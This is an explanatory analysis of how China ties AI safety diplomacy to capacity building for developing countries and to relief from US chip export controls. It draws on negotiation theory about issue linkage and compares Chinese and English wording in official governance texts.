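# How Chinese diplomacy links AI safety cooperation to capacity building and technology access

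## Background: AI risk talks, capacity building and export controls

China's government seldom negotiates about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) separately from other issues. At the United Nations, its diplomats combine these dangers with help for developing countries. Its documents on AI governance pair them with appeals to remove barriers to technology, and in talks with the United States its officials have raised the dangers alongside complaints about American limits on chip sales. Negotiators call this linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on progress on another, or presenting the two as a package.

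The link between AI safety talks and chip sales has varied. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI risk, where the Chinese delegation stated its "solemn position" on US "restrictions and repression", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. None of the eight entries in the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions US restrictions on technology. Most of those restrictions were still in force, according to *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), a South China Morning Post report reprinted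 in The Korea Times.

A readout, the account a government publishes after a meeting, is selective, so someone may have raised a matter that it omits. But a government that wants a grievance on the record can include it in the readout, as China did in 2024. It is unclear why the complaint later disappeared from the record while its cause remained, and whether combining risk talks with other demands helps or hurts them.

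### What "AI safety" covers in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for accidents and unwanted behaviour by an AI system, and "security" for protection against malicious actors such as hackers, data thieves or hostile states. A Chinese official who speaks of *rengong zhineng anquan* may mean AI safety, AI security or both, so the translator has to choose. *Anquan* also appears in *shuju anquan* (data security) and *guojia anquan* (national security).

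The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted in English after a conference in Shanghai, shows the range of topics included under AI safety. Its article on the subject covers risk assessment, testing, a tiered system for managing AI by category, and the sharing of information about threats and emergencies. It also covers personal data, controls on how developers collect training data, research to make models easier to interpret, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. Parts of this list would be familiar to a safety researcher at an American AI company, and other parts to a data-protection regulator or a police cybercrime unit. The subject also includes loss of control over AI. When Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he spoke of guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according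 to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an agreement to discuss AI *anquan* settles little about the agenda. The overlap also matters because Washington defends its export controls on national security grounds. A Chinese diplomat can argue that the controls themselves damage *anquan* without leaving the topic, although in English the argument can sound like a change of subject.

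The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and that the White House now writes "super intelligence" where others write "AI". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American summary of the September summit is the same as the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

### Why chips matter and how the United States controls them

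Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that ordinary processors are too slow. Specialised chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD carry out thousands of these operations at once, and developers connect tens of thousands of them to train the largest models. They need more chips to run the finished model for users. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate with more chips, more electricity, more time or more efficient software, so chip restrictions mostly make development slower and more expensive rather than prevent it.

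Only a few companies can supply this hardware. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print their circuits. Much of the supply chain relies on American technology, which gives the US government leverage over it.

Washington used that hold in October 2022, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to China's AI chip supply. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or services abroad or require a licence for it. The department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment with which Chinese factories might learn to make their own. It gave mainly military reasons, saying that advanced chips and supercomputers help China's armed forces design weapons and plan operations. It also cited surveillance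 and human rights abuses. In May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks, a US official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that such technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation".

The United States then expanded the controls several times, partly in response to chips Nvidia had designed to comply with them. The 2022 rules covered chips that were very fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions in China with slower connections. In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the test to cover those versions too, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing power. In December 2024 the department added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and put about 140 more companies on its blacklist. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, it issued a rule that would have required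 licences for advanced chips across most of the world and, for the first time, for the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main provisions.

The idea of extending the controls beyond hardware was not new by then. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Manoj Harjani noted that US officials were considering limits on exports of AI models, and that there were proposals to restrict cloud computing, through which customers rent time on chips in someone else's data centre. Technology access thus has several layers: chipmaking machines, chips, rented computing power, finished models, and the know-how to build any of these. A government can allow access to one layer while blocking another.

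One of the two main forms of export control applies to goods. A company that wants to sell a listed chip to a listed destination applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describing the product, the buyer and the intended use. Officials can approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Under the 2022 rules, officials had to start from a presumption of refusal for the most powerful chips bound for China. American rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American tools or designs, so a sale from Taiwan to China can require US permission.

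Since 16 November 2026, chip suppliers have needed US permission to sell advanced chips to data centres in any country that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The same rule requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

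The other form of export control applies to particular buyers. The Entity List names companies and institutions to which exporters may not send specified American goods without a licence, even if other customers in the same country can buy those goods freely. People often call it a blacklist, though it restricts supply to the listed company rather than banning all dealings with it. A listed company could get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended them to subsidiaries in which a listed company holds at least 50 percent. China responded that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms* (2025).

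Licensing also makes the controls easy to bargain over. A president can offer relief, meaning any easing of export controls, blacklists or related sanctions on China, without repealing a law. His officials can license one model of chip, cap the quantity, remove one company from a blacklist or suspend a rule for a year. They can reverse all of these steps just as quickly, which a Chinese negotiator has to consider before making a lasting concession in return.

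### Who speaks for China

The Foreign Ministry represents China at the UN and has led its talks on AI risk. Yang Tao, the ministry's head of North American and Oceanian affairs, co-chaired the Geneva meeting, according to Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. In May 2026 the ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

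The Commerce Ministry negotiates with American trade officials, responds to US export controls and administers China's own, including the licences that foreign manufacturers need for Chinese rare-earth metals and magnets. China's export controls give the ministry bargaining power that the Foreign Ministry mostly lacks on its own.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, drafts the five-year plans, in which technological self-reliance has become a central aim. It also houses the office that coordinates the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Because it deals with both domestic industry and overseas cooperation projects, it has an interest in what China's AI companies can buy and what China can offer other countries.

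The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists the members of the Chinese delegation in Geneva as officials from the Foreign Ministry, the planning commission, the ministries for science and for industry, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It does not mention the Commerce Ministry. The list may be incomplete, but if it is right, the delegation could protest against chip controls without including the ministry best placed to offer something in exchange for easing them.

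These boundaries become less clear under pressure. Both ministries attacked Washington's November 2026 rule the day after it was issued. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman promised "necessary measures" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*), while the Commerce Ministry explicitly threatened "countermeasures" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). The party leadership and the vice-premiers rank above both ministries. One vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI safety with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in September 2026, The Korea Times reported, so economic officials had by then taken a direct part in the risk talks.

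### Three different links

At the UN, China links AI safety with development through capacity building, which means helping countries build, use and govern AI by providing training, infrastructure, funding, or shared models and data. China won the General Assembly's backing for this agenda with a resolution in July 2024. The Action Plan also calls on leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training, datasets, and platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. Safety and development overlap because a government without trained staff or computing power cannot test the AI systems that its hospitals and banks import.

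China links safety with open technology in its governance documents. The Action Plan calls for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" in an article on innovation, eight articles before the one on safety. It does not mention the United States or export controls, and its call for open flows of technology covers only "non-sensitive" resources. The plan does not make cooperation on safety conditional on the removal of barriers, but a government that endorses the plan endorses both.

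With Washington, China links talks on AI risk to relief from export controls, which the US government can grant by administrative decision. The condition can also be much firmer here. Former Biden administration officials have said that in Geneva the Chinese tied progress on AI safety to the unwinding of the chip controls, according to The Korea Times. The published Chinese account records a protest but no explicit condition. The difference matters because cooperation can continue for years despite a protest, but a condition that the other side refuses to meet can end it. The two governments held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years, which the Tsinghua University scholar Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given the speed of AI development.

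### Timeline

- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
- 17–18 October 2023: The department tightens those rules; a day later Xi announces China's Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials discuss AI risk in Geneva.
- 1 July 2024: The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311 on AI capacity building, which China proposed.
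- 26 July 2025: The conference in Shanghai publishes the Action Plan.
- 30 October 2025: Xi and Trump, meeting in South Korea, reach a one-year deal that partly rolls back trade and technology controls, as reported in Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.
- 19 May 2026: China's Foreign Ministry confirms that the presidents agreed in Beijing to a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
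- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits the United States; the two governments agree to establish the AI dialogue and an incident channel.
- 16–17 November 2026: Washington restricts remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatens countermeasures.
- 19 November 2026: Xi and Trump meet in Shenzhen, and Xi calls for closer coordination on AI safety risks.

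## How tying issues together changes a negotiation

Much of the theory of linkage dates from around 1980, when economists and political scientists wanted to explain negotiations over trade, the oceans and the demands of developing countries. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, defined linkage as conduct on one issue that depends on how another state behaves on a different one. Because this definition covers both favours and threats, Stein distinguished mutual linkage, which leaves both states better off than if each had acted alone, from linkage based on coercion or threats.

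### Why negotiators join issues

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the prominent cases of their time, a government seemed to be using a veto or dominant position in one field to win concessions in another. They also described a reason for linkage that does not depend on power, which they drew from the economic theory of exchange. One government may want fishing rights badly and care little about a tariff, while its neighbour has the opposite priorities. Neither would give way without getting something in return, but both gain from a swap.

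In a doctoral dissertation on bargaining in international institutions, McKibben argues that governments with opposed interests on every issue can still cooperate if they weight the issues differently. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, models a president who needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government. Congress would veto any change to one policy and the foreign government would veto any change to another, so neither policy can change on its own. When the president offers both changes together, each objector accepts a loss on one policy in exchange for a gain on the other.

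Adding issues can also ruin a negotiation. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, treated the agenda as something negotiators choose and examined how their choices affect the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. A new issue can create or widen this zone, but it can also shrink or eliminate it if one side would lose more on that issue than it would gain from everything else. Removing an issue can have any of these effects too, so a negotiator can sometimes save a deal by dropping a demand. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), a theoretical paper on countries that share both trade and pollution, finds that requiring countries to settle both subjects together sometimes helps cooperation, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes hinders it.

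Linking issues also makes negotiations harder to conduct. Sebenius mentions complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, the need for more information and the difficulty of organising the talks. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) also warn of transaction costs in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*. In China's case, the division of work between the Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry is one such difficulty.

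Sebenius's third possibility is that the stronger side uses linkage to take most of the gains. Musgrave's main example is President Richard Nixon's effort between 1969 and 1972 to get Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States. Nixon succeeded by linking textiles to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Textile imports from Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the American industry, and Washington had similar leverage, but Nixon refused to mix trade with security there. Musgrave concludes that a president's freedom to resist linkage may matter more than the ability to impose it. A Chinese demand for relief therefore does not by itself link the issues in the talks. Washington can decline to discuss the second issue, as a US official did before the Geneva meeting.

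Whether the other side accepts a link depends partly on whether it believes the issues belong together. Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, draws on a distinction between tactical linkage, in which a government joins unrelated issues to gain leverage, and substantive linkage, in which the parties join issues because they have come to think they cannot solve one without the other. Haas examined how new knowledge turns separate problems into a single one, and his cases included technology transfer to developing countries.

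The link between capacity building and AI safety is arguably substantive, since testing AI systems takes trained staff and computing power. The link between chip controls and risk talks is more contested. American officials can treat it as tactical, because two governments can warn each other about a dangerous AI system whatever chips they sell. Chinese officials can answer that the controls themselves harm *anquan* (safety or security), which would make the link substantive in Haas's terms. Unless they persuade Washington of this, the argument can only increase what the United States must concede in return for talks.

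### Protests, conditions, trades and packages

The word "linkage" covers several practices that commit a government to very different things. Four of them recur in Chinese diplomacy on AI.

A **protest** is a complaint with no condition attached. For example, a delegation objects to export controls, records the objection in its readout and carries on with the meeting. This falls outside Stein's definition because the delegation's conduct does not depend on the answer. It still belongs here because a protest can precede a demand, and outsiders often cannot tell from a readout whether the delegation also set a condition in the meeting.

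A **condition** is a refusal to start or continue talks without relief. The government that sets it gives up the benefits of the talks until the other side grants that relief. Stein observed that the credibility of a threat depends partly on whether the government could reverse the threatened action. Because a suspended dialogue is easy to resume, a government risks little by threatening suspension, but the other side can also easily wait it out.

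A **trade** exchanges relief for a specific concession. For example, the United States might license one type of chip in return for China's agreement to share safety test results. If the two sides deliver at different times, *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that the one that moves first has to trust the other and risks being exploited. The risks differ here because the United States can withdraw a licence for future sales, while China cannot take back test results that American officials have read.

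A **package** is a set of items that governments adopt or reject together. *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) distinguishes weak packages from strong ones. In a weak package, several issues share an agenda, but negotiators can settle each at its own pace. In a strong package, the rules require a single agreement on everything. A UN resolution normally comes close to a strong package, since states vote on the text as a whole. Most summits are weak packages, since leaders may discuss chips, soybeans and AI but agree on only one.

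### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China are considering a risk accord, under which each would limit some dangerous use of AI and let the other check that it had done so. China also wants relief. The payoffs below are invented to make the logic easy to follow and are not estimates for either country. Each government's payoff without a deal is zero, and each accepts any deal that gives it more than zero. Halving the relief halves its value to both sides.

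| Deal (invented payoffs) | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk accord alone | +4 | −1 | China refuses |
| Full relief alone | −6 | +5 | The US refuses |
| Accord with full relief | −2 | +4 | The US refuses |
| Accord with half relief | +1 | +1.5 | Both accept |

China might lose slightly from the accord because inspectors would learn about its laboratories, and the United States might lose from relief because China's armed forces could use the chips. Each item would therefore fail on its own. Combining the accord with full relief would also fail, because the United States would lose 6 from the relief and gain only 4 from the accord. With half relief, the United States would lose 3 and gain 4, while China would gain 2.5 and lose 1, so both would come out ahead.

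Both sides can also gain from amounts of relief other than half. If *r* is the share of full relief that Washington grants, the United States ends up with 4 − 6*r* and China with −1 + 5*r*. Both results are positive whenever *r* is between one-fifth and two-thirds. The United States gets almost all the gain when *r* is near one-fifth, and China does when it is near two-thirds, so the two would still bargain over the share. This range exists because Washington can grant partial relief, which a Chinese demand for the removal of every control would rule out.

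How the issues are linked matters as much as how much relief is offered. If China made half relief a condition for opening talks, Washington would have to give up 3 before it knew whether an accord would follow. If the two sides deliver at different times, whichever goes first takes a similar risk. China could sign the accord and never receive the licences, leaving it at −1, or Washington could issue the licences and get no accord, leaving it at −3. A package that takes effect on a single day, or in small matching steps, reduces this risk, but either government could still break its word later.

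If China instead gains 2 from the accord itself, perhaps because its leaders also fear losing control of advanced AI, both governments would accept the accord on its own. The United States would get +4 and China +2, and Washington would not need to offer anything extra. If China still insisted on full relief, the United States would end up at −2 and reject the deal, and both governments would lose an accord they wanted. China's threat to refuse is weak, because carrying it out would mean giving up its own gain of 2.

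But Washington may not know that. If American negotiators believed that the accord left China worse off by 1, they might offer half relief in exchange, and China would finish with 4.5 instead of 2. A Chinese government that wants a risk accord for its own sake therefore has a reason to appear reluctant. It might even refuse a good accord once to make its next threat more believable. A delegation's statements about its interest in safety are thus poor evidence of that interest, and this includes an American delegation's claim that it doesn't need an accord.

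Suppose that China values full relief at 1 instead of 5, as it might if Chinese companies lost interest in American chips, and that the other numbers in the first example stay the same. Half relief is then worth only 0.5 to China, less than its loss of 1 from the accord, so China refuses. Full relief would only offset that loss, and Washington would not grant that much anyway. For any share of relief to satisfy both sides, China would have to value full relief at more than 1.5. Weaker demand for chips therefore does not necessarily make cooperation on risk easier. Chinese diplomats might stop asking for relief and still decline the accord, and Washington could no longer use relief to win their consent.

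American payoffs can also rule out any deal that both sides would accept. If the United States lost more than 20 from full relief, because officials thought that the chips would decide a war, then it would lose more from even the one-fifth share that China needs than it would gain from the accord. It would then have good reason to refuse to negotiate over export controls. But it could also refuse as a bargaining tactic, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference from the refusal alone.

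The value of having no deal can also change. *To Link or Not to Link?* (McKibben, 2014), which tests its argument on climate negotiations, explains decisions to add or drop issues partly by what governments stand to lose if the talks fail. In the example, suppose that AI becomes more dangerous, so that without an accord the United States would fall to −3 while every other number stays the same. Washington would then prefer even the accord with full relief, at −2. The more a government fears AI, the more its counterpart can demand in return for cooperating, which gives anxious governments another reason not to reveal their fears.

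### Evidence from trade and alliance talks

A single number for each country doesn't show which groups within it win and lose. Davis studied agricultural trade, where the groups that lose from liberalisation are known for being well organised. She compared 267 cases in which the United States negotiated with Japan or the European Union over barriers to particular farm products between 1970 and 1999. Major liberalisation was substantially more likely when the negotiation formally linked agriculture to industrial issues. In the Uruguay Round, a worldwide trade negotiation that covered both, Japan agreed in 1993 to end its ban on rice imports.

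Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that negotiating issues as a package changes who lobbies. When a government negotiates over rice alone, rice farmers protest and car makers stay out of it. If a deal on cars depends on a deal on rice, the car makers have to argue for both. The link must be credible, because companies that expect their government to settle their own issue separately have no reason to fight the farmers. Davis credits institutions with providing that credibility. American threats had a more mixed record in her cases. In 1992 the threat of duties on European wine and wheat products helped to produce a compromise on oilseed subsidies, but the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef even after Washington imposed sanctions.

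Much of this research tends to focus on agreements and overlook failed talks. To address this, Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected both failed and successful attempts to form European alliances between 1860 and 1945, and matched negotiations that were otherwise similar. Those in which a government offered a trade concession were substantially more likely to end in an alliance. Not every kind of linkage is as effective. Musgrave cites work by Michael Tomz that found little sign of creditors forcing countries to repay their debts by threatening their trade.

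These findings transfer only partly to chips and AI risk. By Davis's logic, a package would give Nvidia a reason to support a risk accord, because the accord would bring it sales. But the main opponents of easing chip controls in Washington invoke national security, and higher profits for a chip company would not address their objection. The United States and China also have no standing negotiation like the Uruguay Round that obliges them to settle chips and AI risk together. The governments in Poast's study were considering whether to fight on the same side, whereas American officials restrict chips because they think they might one day fight China. His result is best read as evidence that an offer of economic gain can bring about a security agreement between governments that already have some reason to want one.

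### Three explanations of China's linkage

The theory does not explain why China links AI risk to other issues. At least three reasons are plausible, and they lead to different expectations about what Chinese diplomats will do next.

The explanation from **principle** is that Chinese leaders object to the US controls because they regard them as illegitimate, much as a government might contest a border regardless of the land's value. If so, the demand should persist whatever Washington offers, including partial relief, and should appear in every forum, even where raising it puts China at a disadvantage. It should also outlast any commercial need for American chips. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be Chinese silence while the controls remain in force, especially in documents that China writes itself. China's list of results from the September 2026 summit is such evidence,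 but it is only one document, and within two months both ministries were attacking a new American rule.

If China is **bargaining**, its negotiators can be expected to ask for specific concessions, such as a licence for a named chip or the removal of a company from a blacklist, and to drop each demand once the United States has met it. They can also be expected to bring officials who can offer something in return, and to press hardest when relief is most valuable to China. It would count against this explanation if China refused to say what concessions would satisfy it, or kept pressing a demand just as hard after Washington had met it. A new demand about a different chip would not count against it, because successful bargainers often come back for more. Nor would silence after China had lost interest in the chips, since the worked example predicts that.

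If the aim is **coalition leadership**, the linkage is meant to appeal to other developing countries. China presents itself as their spokesman. Many of them also resent sanctions and lack computing power, and a common complaint about technology barriers helps to hold them together. Haas's essay describes a similar case from the 1970s, when the Group of 77, a large and varied bloc of developing countries at the UN, demanded a single programme for many different commodities. Haas reports the political scientist Robert Rothstein's view that the bloc joined these commodities for tactical reasons, solely to keep its members together. Haas himself called the package in the Law of the Sea talks the result of "a negotiating strategy adopted by the weak". *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, quotes this passage and disputes it.

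If this explanation is right, China should be loudest at the UN and in other meetings with developing countries, where it should complain about barriers in general terms that fit many members' grievances. It should be quieter in closed talks with Washington. Evidence against the explanation would include a Chinese delegation pressing the point hardest in private, or a deal in which China won chips for itself and dropped its demands on behalf of others. The Geneva meeting of 2024 is hard to classify because it took place behind closed doors but Beijing published its protest afterwards. The former Biden administration officials' account of a firmer condition is stronger evidence because it concerns what the Chinese delegation said in the room.

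The coalition explanation for linking issues is the least worrying for talks on AI risk. According to Haas, Rothstein thought a bloc could keep its most ambitious demands as a symbol of unity without attaching them to every item on the agenda. If so, China could keep denouncing technology barriers at the United Nations while its officials agreed with American officials on how to report an AI incident.

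More than one explanation may be true, because different Chinese institutions speak in different places and skilled negotiators often present a negotiable demand as a matter of principle. China's response to an actual offer of relief would distinguish the explanations better than any speech. After a substantial offer, a government acting on principle would keep complaining everywhere. A government that was bargaining would state its terms and stop raising that demand once Washington met them. A government leading a coalition would settle with Washington but keep complaining at the UN.

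## China's argument that technology barriers stand in the way of safe AI

Chinese officials have complained about barriers to technology in their main statements on AI governance since October 2023, though the wording softened in 2025. The complaint appeared among proposals for development in the 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan, but President Xi Jinping put it in a passage on risk in July 2026. This change matters for diplomacy because a claim that export controls make AI less safe would give Chinese negotiators a reason to raise the controls in any talks on AI risk, whereas a general appeal for openness doesn't require anything specific of Washington.

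### The 2023 Initiative in English and Chinese

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. A day earlier, the US Commerce Department had extended its chip rules to Nvidia's A800 and H800, International Business Times reported. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted the initiative with an American "blockade". Officials are very unlikely to have drafted its eleven proposals in a day, but they may have sharpened a sentence or chosen the date in response to the new rules.

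The fourth proposal in the English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, affirms that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and calls for open-source technology. It also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as barriers and supply-chain disruption caused by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

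Each phrase has a likely target, although the Initiative names none. The Netherlands and Japan had joined the United States that year in restricting sales of chipmaking machines, which fits "exclusive groups". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the UN phrase for sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. Most developing countries vote every year for a General Assembly resolution against such measures, so by using the phrase China presents chip restrictions as something those countries already condemn.

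The Chinese original, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is harsher.

| Chinese | Official English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | "to obstruct other countries from developing AI" | maliciously obstructing other countries' AI development |
| 制造发展壁垒 | "creating barriers" | creating barriers to development |
| 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | "disrupting the global AI supply chain" | maliciously cutting the global AI supply chain |

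The Chinese passage uses the word *eyi* (恶意), "maliciously", twice, and the English one has no equivalent. The word makes the complaint angrier but also narrower, since an American official could reply that a rule meant to keep chips from an army is not malicious. The English covers obstruction from any motive. Most foreign diplomats will know this milder version, which the United Nations circulated as a General Assembly document. Beijing kept using the Initiative after newer texts appeared. In November 2025, China opened a submission to a UN commission on science and technology with the Initiative (China, 2025).

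The Initiative does not claim that barriers make AI less safe. The proposal directly after the one on barriers deals with safety, and covers testing by level of risk and human control over AI. The Initiative comes closest to linking barriers and safety in its final proposal, which asks countries to help developing states close the gap in "AI and its governance capacity".

### Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai

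Chinese Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference, an annual industry and policy event in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. He warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, according to Parwaz Radio's *China's Premier takes aim at AI 'Monopoly' as US effort quickens* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Li mentioned chips but did not name any country.

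News reports differ on what Li said about shortages of AI chips and limits on exchanges of talent. In the Reuters account that Dawn carried, he spoke of regulating AI's growing risks and listed both among the bottlenecks. Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, writes that Li warned such shortages would follow if access to AI were not open. Li was therefore either describing a problem China already had, of which the American controls were an obvious cause, or predicting the effects of monopoly in general.

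The state news agency's English report, Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), omits Li's complaints about chips and monopoly. It includes his call for a balance between development and security and his insistence that humans must control AI. An editor may have cut the speech for length, so a complaint's absence from one official report does not prove that a Chinese leader has dropped it.

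### A close reading of the Action Plan

The conference published the Global AI Governance Action Plan on the day of Li's speech. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, described aligning AI with development goals as the central one of the plan's six principles. The plan's request to "reduce and remove technology barriers" is the last of five tasks in point 2, after items such as research platforms and closer coordination of regulation. Point 2 does not define these barriers or identify who created them. Chip licence requirements would presumably count, but so might incompatible technical standards or Chinese rules that keep out foreign software.

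Point 5 asks for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". In the English text that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted, the surrounding sentences deal with open-source software, technical documentation and the interfaces through which programs connect to a model, so the phrase may not cover chips. The plan does not define "non-sensitive". Washington maintains that the chips it controls are sensitive, so even if the phrase does cover chips, an American official could accept point 5 without changing any rules. A Chinese official could also use the qualifier to justify keeping a technology in China.

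Point 10 covers safety but does not mention barriers. Point 12 includes one safety measure, the mutual recognition of safety assessments, as part of the capacity building that leading AI countries should offer developing ones. Under mutual recognition, a government accepts the result of another country's test instead of repeating it. That would spare a country without a testing laboratory the cost of building one. It could also open markets, since a model that had passed an assessment in China could be sold abroad without a second test. The country whose assessments others accept would gain commercially, and those others would be relying on its definition of a safe model. The plan sets no criteria for the tests and does not say who would check the assessors.

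The Action Plan is softer in tone than the Initiative. It drops the Initiative's references to exclusive groups, monopolies, unilateral coercive measures and the equal right to develop AI, and it never uses the verb "oppose", which appears four times in the English text of the Initiative. But its request is broader. The Initiative objected to barriers created by particular means, while point 2 of the plan calls on governments to remove technology barriers without specifying which ones.

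The softer tone probably has more to do with the form of the document than with a change of policy. China wanted foreign governments and organisations to support the plan, and an accusation against Washington would have put some of them off. Chinese and American officials were also negotiating over trade that summer. China's circumstances had changed since 2023 as well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that matched leading American systems despite less advanced chips, as Sobhan notes, so Beijing could present itself as a supplier of AI as well as a victim of restrictions. In April it had begun to require export licences for several rare-earth metals and magnets, which made it more awkward to complain publicly about supply chains being cut. A change of policy is the least likely reason, since Li attacked monopoly and restrictions from the conference stage on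 the same day.

### How the complaint moved into the safety passage

Xi addressed risk in the second of four main points in his keynote address at the same conference on 17 July 2026. He asked for laws, monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency responses that would keep AI under human control. He then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". Ng and Chan (2026) interpreted this as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology in their Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

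Xi's complaint fits its context better in Chinese than in English, as the bilingual text of *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026) shows. The word *anquan* (安全) appears first in the aim of making AI "secure and controllable" (*anquan kekong*, 安全可控), then in the call for a safety baseline (*anquan dixian*, 安全底线), and finally in the complaint itself, which is about the over-extension of national security (*guojia anquan*, 国家安全). Xi introduced the complaint with *tongshi* (同时), which here means "at the same time". The official translation uses "in the meantime", which makes the complaint sound more like an aside.

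By placing the complaint there, Xi treated national-security restrictions and AI risk as parts of one subject, but he did not say that the restrictions make AI more dangerous. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a plan that day, described in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), that keeps the two apart. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight headings, which include access to computing power and cooperation on safety governance as separate items.

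The complaint then disappeared for a time. On 28 September 2026, days after the summit in Washington, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), which does not mention barriers or overstretched security. By mid-November, after a new American rule on remote access to chips, the ministry was attacking US restrictions again. These few cases suggest that Beijing complains most at international gatherings that it hosts and right after new controls, and least in the days around a successful summit. That pattern is consistent with a government leading a coalition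 of developing countries, but also with one merely reacting to events.

### Can a state govern AI without the means to build it?

None of these official texts contains a complete argument that barriers make AI less safe, though Chinese scholars supply some of the missing steps. The strongest version would be that removing barriers is part of making AI safe because states without AI capacity cannot govern AI, every state has a right to acquire that capacity, withholding technology destroys the trust that safety work depends on, and safety rules written by a few leading states will protect those states' lead.

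The claim about capacity is the easiest to defend. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao Xu and his team at Fudan University in Shanghai describe developing countries that lack infrastructure, cannot afford the technology and have little ability to govern it (Yao 2026). A health ministry that imports a model for reading X-rays, for instance, needs local patient records, staff and computers to test it, or it has to rely on the seller's claims. Yao therefore lists safety evaluation tools alongside computing infrastructure and models for neglected languages, and argues that short training courses or equipment purchases will not be enough.

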